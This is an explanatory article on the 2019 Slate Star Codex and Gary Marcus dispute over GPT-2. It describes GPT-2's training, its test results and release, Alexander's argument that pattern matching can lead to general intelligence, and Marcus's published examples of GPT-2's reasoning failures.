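# The Slate Star Codex–Gary Marcus exchange over GPT-2 and general intelligence

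## What was GPT-2, and who was arguing about it?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in pages from the web, and it wrote paragraphs fluent enough to pass at a glance for human work. It could also do some translation, summarising and question answering without being trained for those tasks.

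GPT-2 became evidence in a dispute about general intelligence, the ability to reason and learn across many kinds of task, as people do. Within a week of the announcement, Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that GPT-2 was a step toward it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, began publishing GPT-2's mistakes that October, and in January 2020 he concluded that the approach had so far failed. Both men thought the prose impressive and the content often nonsense. They disagreed about whether a bigger program of the same kind would produce less nonsense, or whether guessing words is the wrong foundation for understanding anything.

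### How a program that guesses words can write

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues that OpenAI published with the announcement, describes how they built GPT-2's list of 50,257 tokens. They started from the 256 possible values of a byte, the basic unit of stored text, and merged sequences that often occur together into longer units. A common word usually gets its own token, while a rare name is split into several. Because bytes can spell out any text, the model can assign a probability to any string, including one with typing errors.

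GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens of text and computes a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens that might come next. It does this with a Transformer, a type of neural network that can use every earlier token in the text. A neural network is in effect a very large formula, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. Alexander's first Slate Star Codex post on the subject, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, contrasted GPT-2 with older text generators, which guess the next word from the last word or the last ten.

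Multiplying the successive guesses gives the probability of a whole text. For a text made of tokens s₁ to sₙ:

p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Training raises this product for text that people wrote. At each position, the training software computes a penalty, called the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

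Suppose a page contains "I speak fluent Greek." and the model has processed "I speak". It gives "fluent" a probability of 0.5, then "Greek" 0.25, then the full stop 0.8. The three losses, in natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. They sum to 2.30, which is minus the logarithm of 0.1, the probability of the three tokens together (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8). The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the probability of "Greek" rises to 0.5, its loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. With the original probabilities, the perplexity is about 2.2.

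Nothing in this calculation refers to truth, or to any task. The loss depends only on which token came next on the page.

The predictor needs little extra machinery to write text. The user supplies an opening, called a prompt. The program computes the probabilities for the next token, draws one at random in proportion to them, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A few hundred repetitions produce an essay. For its published samples, OpenAI restricted each draw to the most probable candidates, a method called top-k sampling. If the program instead takes the single most probable token every time, a prompt always yields the same continuation. With random draws, the continuation can differ on every run, so a single good or bad answer, including the impressive and absurd outputs that people shared in 2019, is weak evidence about the model.

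### Why guessing words might teach a program other tasks

OpenAI trained four versions, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. Strictly, GPT-2 is the name of the largest, the "1.5 billion" model, but people soon used it for all four. OpenAI trained them on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. To find pages that someone had thought worth reading, Radford and colleagues used only links from Reddit, a discussion site, that had earned at least three points from other users. They left out Wikipedia because many standard tests draw on it and they did not want the model to have seen the answers.

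The researchers hoped that ordinary web pages already contained demonstrations of tasks. On one page in the collection, somebody complains about the word "perfume" and adds that it sounds better in French: "parfum". A program predicting the text after "in French:" will do better if it can translate. Radford and colleagues also wrote that a system that handles many tasks has to model p(output | input, task), the probability of an output given the input and the task. Language can state the task, the input and the output in one string, so a perfect predictor of such strings would have to be able to do the tasks.

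The argument concerns a perfect predictor, which nobody has. In a simplified set-up, the researchers found that large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than under direct instruction. In the paper, they set out to test whether models could also learn tasks from the messy text of the web.

### What GPT-2 could do

Radford and colleagues ran the tests zero-shot, which usually means that the model does a task with no examples in the prompt and no training for that task. They used the term a little more loosely. They never adjusted the model's parameters for a task, but for translation and factual questions they put a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model would continue the pattern.

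The table compares GPT-2's scores with those of crude methods, specialised systems and, where available, people. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. BLEU and ROUGE do something similar for translations and summaries. Higher is better on all three.

| Task | GPT-2 | Crude method | Specialised system | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA, F1) | 55 | – | nearly 89 | 89 |
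| Ambiguous pronouns (Winograd schemas, % right) | 70.7 | 50 (guessing) | 63.7 | over 92 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | – | 33.5 | – |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | slightly more (word-by-word substitution) | – | – |
| News summaries (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | 21.0 (three random sentences) | 32.8 | – |
| Factual questions (% exactly right) | 4.1 | 1.0 (commonest answer for the question type) | 30 to 50 | – |

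GPT-2's most striking result was in reading comprehension. It was tested on CoQA, a set of conversations about short documents in which some questions, such as "Why?", depend on earlier ones. Without training on any of CoQA's question-and-answer pairs, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 of them. It was still far behind the best system. The researchers found that it often relied on simple tricks, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document.

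GPT-2 set a record on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, so that a reader needs common sense to choose. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" could refer to the trophy or the suitcase. The researchers compared the probabilities GPT-2 gave to the two readings and counted the higher one as its answer, rather than asking it the question directly. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the previous record beside the human score, and GPT-2 beat that record by seven points. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test has only 273 items. Seven points is about 19 sentences, and with a sample that small a score can easily be off by five points in either direction.

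GPT-2 did best at predicting words, the task it was trained on. It outperformed every earlier model on seven of eight standard collections of text, including models trained on those collections. One was LAMBADA, whose passages end in a word that people can guess only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 lowered the perplexity there from 99.8 to 8.6. It picked the right final word 52.7% of the time, or 63.2% once the researchers filtered out words such as "the" that rarely end a sentence. The previous record was 59.2%, and people score above 95%.

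The other results were poor. GPT-2's summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, and ten points lower than the article's first three sentences. They muddled details, such as how many cars a crash involved. But one finding impressed people at the time. The researchers prompted for a summary by adding "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after the article, and without that cue the score fell from 21.4 to 15.0. So the model was responding to something like a request in ordinary language, even though it did the job badly.

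GPT-2's translations into French were slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. It did better translating from French, where it could use its knowledge of English, and outperformed several systems that had also learned without paired translations. Radford and colleagues had not expected it to work at all, because they had deliberately filtered out pages in other languages. They later found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of training data.

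GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that can look things up in documents. Radford tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and got 14 right. GPT-2 was right more often when it was more confident, reaching 63.1% on the 1% of questions where it gave its own answer the highest probability. But some of its thirty most confident answers were wrong. It named California as the largest American state by land mass and Montana as the state on Montana's western border.

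The researchers checked whether GPT-2 had memorised the tests by searching its training text for eight-token sequences from the test sets. The average overlap was 3.2% for the standard word-prediction collections, which is less than those collections share with their own training portions. Removing every overlapping item from LAMBADA lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. Memorised test items therefore explain very little of the record scores, though a search for exact matches would miss paraphrases.

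The trend across the four model sizes mattered more to the later argument than any single score. Results generally rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each multiplication of size produced a roughly similar gain. The largest model answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest, which had done no better than the crude baseline. The largest model was also still improving when training stopped. OpenAI predicted that more computing and more data would raise the scores further. This was an early and modest form of what people later called the scaling hypothesis, the claim that models of the same general kind keep gaining abilities as size, data and computation grow. But OpenAI also wrote that, for practical purposes, GPT-2's zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able".

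### Which version could outsiders test?

For most of 2019 the model behind those scores was not available to the public. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, and in February it released only the smallest version and the paper. It let out the larger ones in stages (its later announcements count their parameters slightly differently from the paper, as 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million):

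- February 2019: the 124-million version.
- May 2019: the 355-million version, with a large file of sample outputs from all four sizes. The same month a developer, Adam King, opened TalktoTransformer.com, where anyone could type a prompt and read the continuation.
- August 2019: the 774-million version. By then, OpenAI reported, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters.
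- 5 November 2019: the full version, which The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the same day.

One reason OpenAI gave for the last step was a survey by Cornell University researchers in which readers rated the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, so OpenAI judged that releasing the larger one would add little risk. The survey did not measure whether the text was accurate or made sense.

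OpenAI's release schedule limited what each side could have seen. In February, Alexander worked from OpenAI's published samples, including a homework essay on the American Civil War and a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*. OpenAI had picked these by hand. It considered them fairly representative, but said that a good sample usually took a few tries, that only about half were reasonable even on familiar subjects, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Marcus, testing in October, could write his own prompts, but the largest version OpenAI had released to the public was half the size of the full model described in the paper. By the time he published his essay, the full model had been out for about two months.

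### Alexander, Marcus and the order of events

Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, a widely read blog on medicine, social science and many other subjects. He approached GPT-2 as an interested outsider, and in his first post about it he admits more than once that the neuroscience and machine learning are getting beyond him. In a 2022 reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus accuses Alexander of attacking a straw man but acknowledges his reputation for being exceptionally fair to ideas he dislikes.

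Before he turned to AI, Gary Marcus studied how children acquire language, in dissertation work with the psychologist Steven Pinker. He founded two AI companies, one of which Uber bought in 2016, and wrote *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. As a nativist, he thinks intelligence needs substantial built-in structure, whereas empiricists think experience can supply almost all of it. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

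The main dates are these.

- **18 February 2019.** Alexander publishes his first post on GPT-2, comparing its stories to dreams.
- **19 February 2019.** He publishes a second, "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence". It answers a machine learning researcher who had written to him about the first and called the program a brute-force pattern matcher. An audio version appears on the SSC Podcast (2019) two days later.
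- **October 2019.** Marcus posts examples on Twitter of GPT-2 failing at simple arithmetic in stories. In the same month The New Yorker (2019) runs a long feature on the program.
- **December 2019.** At NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, Marcus presents a pilot benchmark, a small trial set of test questions, on which GPT-2 gets about 20.6%.
- **January 2020.** Marcus's essay appears in an online magazine about AI, as The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*.
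- **August 2020.** With GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, now in circulation, Marcus and Davis publish a similar critique of it in MIT Technology Review.
- **June 2022.** Alexander, by now writing on a successor blog, answers the 2020 essay in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, replies the next day. Alexander's second post is out by 11 June, the date of its audio version on the SSC Podcast (2022), and Marcus responds to that one too.

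The "2019 exchange" between Marcus and Alexander, as people sometimes call it, was an exchange only in a loose sense. Marcus's essay mentions Alexander's piece in only one sentence, in a passage on how much attention GPT-2 had attracted. There, Marcus cites the podcast version, misspells the blog's name as "StatStarCodex", and doesn't comment on the argument.

Marcus was arguing with other people. His essay in The Gradient opens with a line that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, gave to The New Yorker, and an extract from The Economist's interview with GPT-2. Marcus mainly disputes Sutskever's claim that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. He also disputes a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, who told the Guardian in 2015 that systems that encode thoughts as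 sequences of numbers would eventually have common sense. Both views draw on the much older empiricism of John Locke, and Marcus treats GPT-2 as a test of it.

Alexander made his case eight months before Marcus posted his first tests, and Marcus did not engage with it when he posted them. Alexander responded in 2022 by typing Marcus's old prompts into an advanced version of GPT-3, a model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

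## Why did Slate Star Codex call GPT-2 a step toward general intelligence?

Alexander's case starts from a comparison between GPT-2 and the brain, which he made on 18 February in a Slate Star Codex post that likened GPT-2's stories to dreams. He wrote that the brain takes in sense-data, predicts what will come next, and forms a model of the world in the process. Someone who keeps hearing a chirping noise might arrive at the concept of a bird, because it helps predict whether the noise will go on and whether a winged animal is nearby. GPT-2 predicts words instead, and he thought it had picked up a rudimentary understanding of the American Civil War in much the same way. He allowed that the brain does more than predict. He also thought GPT-2's samples were dreamlike because a sleeping brain keeps predicting with no incoming sense-data to correct it, and GPT-2 has nothing to correct it once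 it has its prompt.

The next day's post, "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", turned the comparison into an argument. A machine learning researcher had told Alexander that GPT-2 was still a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends the internet into slurry. In the text that the SSC Podcast published with its audio version of the post, Alexander says he resisted the urge to answer that the researcher's mother was a pattern matcher too, though he adds that this would have been true.

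1. GPT-2 is a pattern matcher, and so are people.
2. Copying shades into understanding. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a better one changes the words, and the best keeps only the underlying concept, at which point nobody calls it plagiarism.
3. GPT-2 reduces a vast number of human battle scenes to the concept of a battle scene, then builds a new scene from the concept. People do this too, with a more powerful brain.
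4. Originality is the same process with richer ingredients. Weak fantasy writers blend Tolkien and get more Tolkien. Tolkien blended history, experience and older literature and got a new genre. Scientists find patterns in nature that nobody had seen before, and Einstein was very good at it.
5. By learning to predict words, GPT-2 has acquired "faculties" that nobody taught it, such as counting from one to five, matching a word to its acronym and writing poetry.
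6. Reason and other kinds of deep understanding are faculties too. AI systems don't have them yet, but they can learn.
7. A word predictor with near-infinite data and computing power could prove P != NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, and it would still be a pattern matcher. So being a pattern matcher is no bar to intelligence.

"I'm trying to play down humans," Alexander wrote, and he denied that GPT-2 was doing more than other people thought. This makes his argument hard to refute by listing GPT-2's mistakes. He had listed several himself the day before, including characters who appear and vanish and a Ring that becomes two Rings. But it also makes much of his argument depend on claims about people, which he supported mostly with examples from literature and science.

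One difficulty is that two systems can produce similar things by different means. People learn to talk from far less language than GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text, and they can test what they learn by acting on it. In the comments on *Meaningful*, a later Slate Star Codex post, one reader pointed out that a person can learn from an explanation and a couple of examples, while a neural network needs thousands. Another replied that anyone able to read those examples has already had millions of experiences to learn from. Counting those experiences narrows the gap, but people and neural networks may still learn in different ways.

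### How much did GPT-2 copy?

If GPT-2 mostly pasted together sentences from its training pages, the comparison with a careful plagiarist would fail. Researchers checked this in 2021 with a set of analyses called RAVEN ("rating verbal novelty"). They generated text with all four sizes of GPT-2 and three other language models, using 12 methods of picking the next word and prompts of four lengths. They then checked whether its word sequences and sentence structures appeared in the training text. GPT-2 was the largest model whose training text they could get.

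The researchers needed a human baseline because long sequences of words are almost always new, so they ran the same analyses on human writing that the models had not seen in training. GPT-2's list of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens. Its training text has something like 10 billion tokens, so it can contain at most about 10¹⁰ of those sequences. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those on the web.

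Every model produced new material at every level the researchers examined. The generated text was less novel than the human text in small structures, such as which word depends on which, but at least as novel in larger ones, such as the shape of a whole sentence. The models also occasionally copied long passages, some of more than 1,000 words. When the researchers read GPT-2's new text closely, they found that the grammar was usually sound but the meaning was often faulty, with some passages contradicting themselves.

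GPT-2 sometimes copied its training text, but it usually recombined fairly small pieces of it into sentences that nobody had written. Novelty alone is easy to produce, since a program that picks words at random also writes new sentences. Alexander therefore needed the further claim that GPT-2 built its new sentences from concepts.

Later models give some support to the idea that patterns can carry meaning. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) gave language models text in which nonsense strings replaced most or all of the content words, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". One model recovered "He dragged a spare chair" from "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". The surviving words and endings show that a man did something to a thing, but they would fit "He opened a small tin" equally well, so the models presumably also used patterns in the surrounding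 text.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas present the result as evidence against thinking of language models as mimics, databases or blurry copies of the web. The last of these is close to what Alexander's correspondent had in mind. The finding weakens the assumption that pattern matching must be shallow, but it provides little evidence about GPT-2 itself, which was a much weaker program.

### Did it grasp the concepts?

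Alexander illustrated his ranking of plagiarists with a line from school biology, "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell". The second plagiarist changes "powerhouse" to "energy dynamo", and the third also rearranges the sentence. The most careful plagiarist can express the idea in any words.

A plagiarist can rearrange a sentence with a thesaurus and some grammar. But the highest level of paraphrase, putting the idea in any words at all, requires knowing which changes keep it true. "Mitochondria are not the energy dynamos of the cell" is false, though it differs from a good paraphrase by only one word.

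GPT-2 did badly on this point. *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a test that used sets of similar sentences, some sensible (such as "People don't need to use their air conditioner on a lovely day") and some not. A program that understood the subject would give the sensible sentences higher probabilities, but GPT-2 did worse than chance. When it gave a sentence a high probability, it tended to give the opposite sentence a high probability too. The post compares this to a problem with older programs that represented each word by the words that appear near it. "Black" and "white" are opposites, but people use both to describe crayons, walls and dogs, so the programs tended to confuse them.

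The battle scene that impressed Alexander has the same weakness. GPT-2 got the genre right, with a charge, a victory and speeches about never forgetting. But it also had Gimli, who is the dwarf, reassure somebody he calls "dwarf". If GPT-2 had formed a concept of a fantasy battle, the concept covered how such scenes sound but not who was in them.

Sarah Constantin, a blogger who had studied mathematics as a graduate student, thought that readers were supplying much of the sense themselves. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin (2019) reported that OpenAI's published samples all looked normal when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she concentrated. In a news story about unicorns, the animals are named after their "distinctive horn" but have four horns in the next sentence. In a battle scene, the morning mist clears and the day turns to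 dusk. Some of her acquaintances could find nothing wrong with the samples even when she asked them to look for flaws.

She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be taken for a person, if the people judging it were not concentrating. Like Alexander, she was partly playing down humans rather than dismissing GPT-2. She quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who had found that most of his students learned which words go together rather than how the ideas fit. They usually got exam questions wrong when the word associations suggested the wrong answer.

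Hanson's exam questions suggest a better test of understanding than fluent prose. A commenter on *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* explained that people who can define or summarise an idea can usually reason about it too, so teachers can treat the first ability as a sign of the second. In GPT-2 the two abilities did not go together, so a good summary from it was much weaker evidence of understanding than one from a student.

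Spotting absurdities is not a perfect test either. In Slate Star Codex's *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry* (2019), Alexander included a passage of Tennyson's "Ulysses" among machine-written poems. He admitted that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have skimmed it and assumed it contained several mistakes. He wondered, for instance, whether "gloom" could be a verb. But most of Tennyson's oddities make sense on closer reading, while the four-horned unicorn makes even less sense.

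Alexander's fullest answer to the charge that GPT-2 knew only words is the short fable *Meaningful*. Two children read a machine-written sentence about boys splashing each other with water. One says the machine understands water. The other says it knows only how the word "water" relates to words like "splash" and "wet". Two chemists overhear them and say the children don't understand water either, since they know only that a clear, shiny look goes with a cold, wet feeling, and nothing about hydrogen and oxygen. Two angels then say much the same about the chemists. In the comments on Slate Star Codex, Alexander explained that one system of knowledge can match another, but that nobody can claim contact with the real thing while everyone else only manipulates symbols.

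A reader who posted as "daneelssoul" objected that GPT-2 couldn't carry out a method it had read about. A person who reads a description of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others can then use it, because the person takes the text to be about something. GPT-2 treated the same description as one more sample of English to imitate. The fable doesn't rebut this, because the objection doesn't depend on people having any special contact with reality. The objection was fair to GPT-2, but the reader went too far in adding that even very advanced versions could never carry out such a method, since today's language models routinely follow written instructions.

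### From counting to reasoning

When Alexander called GPT-2's skills untaught, he meant that nobody had written rules for them or trained the program on them separately. But the web contains many examples of these skills, such as numbered lists and names followed by their initials in brackets. A program that learns to put "BBC" after "British Broadcasting Corporation" reduces its prediction error each time the phrase comes up.

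Poetry was harder for GPT-2, and Alexander changed his mind within a month about whether it could learn to write in verse. He had tried the small public version and could not get it to rhyme or keep a metre. He decided this was a fundamental limit, because a program with no access to sound could not work out rhythm from letters alone. Then Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and researcher, retrained the same version on 117 megabytes of poetry from before 1923, and it began to produce proper iambic pentameter. In his March post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander said he had been wrong and the program had only lacked data.

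The retrained version rhymed only for short stretches. Given some Alexander Pope to continue, it would write one good couplet, lose the rhyme, then the metre, and end in invented words such as "wholubil". A reader suggested that the errors compound because the program predicts each new line from text that includes its own slightly wrong lines. If each line had a 90% chance of staying in style, ten in a row would have about a 35% chance.

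The episode supports Alexander's argument, because a skill that looked out of reach turned out to need only more examples. It also shows how broadly the word "untaught" can apply, since Gwern wrote no rules of metre but did choose to train the model only on verse.

The three skills that appeared in GPT-2 are weak evidence that the same process can produce reasoning, particularly since they are short, common patterns that people noticed because they worked. Alexander must also assume that reasoning helps a program predict text and that training will therefore produce it. Reasoning plausibly does help, but whether training produces it depends on how much it improves prediction.

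Suppose that one token in 10,000 can be predicted only by reasoning, and that learning to reason raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, but the average loss over all the text falls by only 0.00022. Learning a habit of style that affects one token in 20, and raises the probability of the right one from 0.5 to 0.6, lowers the average loss by about 0.009, some forty times as much. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a small network would learn style long before reasoning, and GPT-2's samples read roughly as if it had.

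A larger network, trained for longer, can also learn skills that improve its predictions only in rare cases. This is a reason to expect more abilities as networks grow, and it fits the rising scores that Radford and colleagues had reported. It doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to reason, because a shortcut that gets most of the difficult tokens right would lower the loss almost as much.

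Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, took the same idea to an extreme. He imagined a hundred thousand chimpanzees, each alone in a chamber, guessing the next word of human texts. Only the best 1% in each generation breed, and this continues for a trillion years. The early winners would favour "the" and "a". Later ones would complete stock phrases, then follow syntax, and eventually they might have something indistinguishable from knowledge and deduction. He argued that selection for a narrow task can produce broad abilities when those abilities help with the task. He did not claim to know whether language models as then built would get that far.

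Constantin thought machine learning in 2019 could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not effortful attention, which includes explicit reasoning. As evidence that the two are separate in people, she described job applicants who all seemed bright in conversation, though most could not solve a simple maths problem. Several readers told her that they could usually judge intelligence from a chat, and she accepted that her experience might not be typical. But her distinction does not depend on that experience. Alexander treated reason as the next in a series of faculties. If Constantin was right, reason was a different kind of faculty, and progress in fluency was poor evidence of progress toward it.

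### The proof of P != NP

Alexander's last step is a thought experiment. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check, but nobody knows a quick way to solve sudokus on ever larger grids. P != NP is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Most computer scientists believed it in 2019, but nobody had proved it.

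Alexander imagined a word predictor with near-infinite computing power and near-infinite training data, including many proofs. It would become extremely good at predicting the next step of any proof. He argued that the simplest model that could do this probably has the same structure as mathematics, or as the brains of mathematicians. If someone typed in "P != NP", the program would predict one step after another until it had a proof, just as GPT-2 predicted one word after another until it had a battle scene.

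A model of mathematics, one of his two candidates for the simplest model, might produce a proof of P != NP. The other candidate, a model of mathematicians, would produce what mathematicians write, and no mathematician had written such a proof.

The training rule favours the mathematicians. Let p(x) be the share of cases in which people continue a given text with the token x, and let q(x) be the probability that the program gives to x. The average loss is

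−Σ p(x) ln q(x)

and it is lowest when q equals p for every token. A perfect predictor therefore continues a text as people would, mistakes included. If nine in ten of the texts that announce a proof of P != NP go on to a faulty argument, the perfect predictor writes a faulty argument nine times in ten.

Commenters on *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2*, another LessWrong post, discussed a similar case. One said that a stronger GPT-2, asked to continue a sentence about a "brilliant solution" to a hard problem, would write what an average internet user thinks is brilliant. Another proposed a prompt whose speaker has won the highest prizes in mathematics and computing. That should help, because a good predictor has to distinguish experts from amateurs. But it raises the standard only to that of the experts in the training text, and a web page that opens with such a boast is quite likely to be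 a joke.

A sufficiently faithful model of mathematicians could imitate years of their work, including the dead ends, and reach a proof that none of them had reached yet. Alexander's near-infinite computing power would allow this, but it would also allow almost anything else. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so a very simple program could list every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one until it found a proof, if one exists. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹⁰ strings of 10,000 characters. Nobody would call that search intelligent. Much of what people admire in a mathematician is the ability to find a proof without such a search, and the thought experiment removes the limits that make this difficult.

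Near-infinite data causes a similar problem. With enough proofs to read, the program might come across the one it needs and copy it. A program with limited data can't rely on memory, so it does better if it finds general rules. Alexander's argument would have been stronger if he had assumed less data.

A small experiment shows that this can happen. Grunewald describes work from 2023 in which Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny Transformer, of the same general design as GPT-2, on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around on a clock. In this arithmetic 100 + 20 makes 7. At first the network memorised the sums in its training set and failed on new ones. After a long period with little change, its errors on new sums dropped to nearly zero. When the researchers looked inside, they found that it was treating each number as an angle on a circle and adding by rotation, with the help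 of identities from school trigonometry such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Nobody had given the network this method. It is a modest version of what Alexander imagined, a predictor whose inner workings came to match a piece of mathematics because this was a good way to predict the answers. But the piece was very small, and every training example was a correct sum.

The thought experiment works as a reply to the researcher even if it isn't realistic, because it shows that calling a program a pattern matcher doesn't settle what the program can do. Grunewald, who quotes Alexander's retort about the researcher's mother, thinks the phrase causes trouble because people use it to mean different things. Some mean that a program only memorises, others that it can't handle unfamiliar cases or can't plan, and each claim can be tested separately.

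Alexander went further and said that if a program proved P != NP by predicting text, this would reveal that intelligence is pattern matching at a high enough level. That doesn't follow, because the proof would show only that prediction is one way to do what mathematicians do. Finding out whether mathematicians also work by prediction would require studying them.

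## What did Marcus test, and what did GPT-2 get wrong?

Marcus tested GPT-2 with prompts about trophies, cookies and lost keys. He typed the beginning of a sentence or a very short story into public demonstrations of the program, stopped where he thought any reader would know how to continue, and published what GPT-2 added.

Marcus began his essay in The Gradient with GPT-2's strengths. Its sentences were almost always grammatical, and in small batches they often passed for a native speaker's. It stayed on topic, though it wandered over long passages, and it kept the same characters, so a passage about Chris and Terry usually led to more about them. It often correctly described an eclipse as the moon blocking the sun. It coped well with typing errors and missing words. Marcus also counted it as a strength that GPT-2 did all this without anyone writing rules about boats or animals.

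In his best examples, the prompt said where the speaker grew up, and GPT-2 had to fill in the language they spoke fluently. It answered Greek for Athens, Italian for Rome, Portuguese for Rio de Janeiro and Mandarin for Shanghai. GPT-2 contains no list of cities and their languages, so it must have learned the connection from text.

### Trophies, keys and hydrochloric acid

Marcus thought GPT-2's inability to follow a simple sequence of events outweighed all of this. When he described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When he described putting one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as 24 cookies and went on to mention topping and filling.

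GPT-2 also got locations wrong. Astral Codex Ten later quoted a prompt in which the narrator leaves some keys in a pub and goes home. The keys should still be in the pub, but GPT-2 put them "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere".

GPT-2 also got causes and effects wrong. Given a water bottle that breaks and loses all its water, it wrote that "6-8 drops of beer" would be left. Marcus published more examples the next month in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), a long paper on what he thought the field should do instead. In one, GPT-2 wrote that if you break a glass bottle of water, the water "will probably roll". In another, the bottle holds toy soldiers, and GPT-2 wrote that they "will probably follow you in there".

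Marcus warned readers not to trust a system like GPT-2 for medical advice. It predicted that someone who drank hydrochloric acid by the bottle would "get sick of it fast". It also predicted that someone who dropped an anvil on a foot could get cramp, so it was best "to do these slowly".

Marcus gave GPT-2 short deductions to complete. For example, everyone in Springfield loves Susan and Peter lives in Springfield, so the correct conclusion is that Peter loves Susan. GPT-2 wrote on one run that Peter hadn't known Susan was a ghost, and on another that he had no love for her. Given "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", it wrote that A is bigger than B, which only repeats the first premise. On a second run it left the answer blank and continued with text about something becoming "a huge hit".

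Finally, Marcus went back to languages and tried five places that he presumed were rarer in the training text. GPT-2 got Figueres, in Spain, right. It gave Creole for the Greek island of Mykonos, Spanish for Cleveland and Trenton, and English for Hamburg. Marcus's explanation, that the training text contained less about these places, is plausible for Mykonos. It is less convincing for Hamburg, the second-largest city in Germany, or for Cleveland, which must come up often on American websites.

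In most of these cases GPT-2 gave the right kind of answer, such as a number or a language, but not the correct one. Marcus pointed this out himself, and the training rule helps explain it. A program that spreads its guesses evenly over 50,257 tokens has a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8, on each one. If it learns that the next token must be one of ten small numbers, but not which one, its loss there falls to ln 10, or about 2.3. Working out the correct number can remove only that remaining 2.3, so nearly four-fifths of the possible improvement comes from learning that a number belongs there, which a program can do without counting trophies.

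In his February paper, Marcus called this "pointillistic" intelligence, meaning that a system works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same.

### Was the trouble only with numbers?

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied to the counting examples that Marcus posted on Twitter in October 2019. Marcus wrote in The Gradient that LeCun dismissed the problem as a quirk of numbers and said the network hadn't been specifically trained on them.

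LeCun had some grounds for this. A commenter in the online discussion *Implications of GPT-2* pointed to 2019 work in which Saxton and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained Transformers on mathematics problems written in ordinary language. The networks then solved such problems at rates well above chance, so a network of GPT-2's general type could learn some arithmetic with training.

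Marcus answered with prompts that contained no numbers. If numbers were the cause of GPT-2's errors, it should do well on questions about animals, objects and places. Each prompt already mentioned the right answer, so GPT-2 only had to pick it out. It sometimes did, but it failed more often than not. Its failures on the prompts about the keys, the broken bottle and Susan's admirers are further evidence against numbers as the cause, since none of those prompts involves arithmetic.

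These examples answer the first half of LeCun's reply well, but not the second. Nobody had specifically trained GPT-2 to keep track of keys either. A defender could say of any failure that the right training would fix it, and tests on GPT-2 alone couldn't settle whether that was true.

### One prompt, three answers

Marcus also complained that GPT-2's answers varied wildly from one trial to the next. He told it that Delphi is in Greece and Venice is in Italy, and asked which language a man from Delphi most likely speaks. It answered Greek, then Latin, then "Coptic Arabic".

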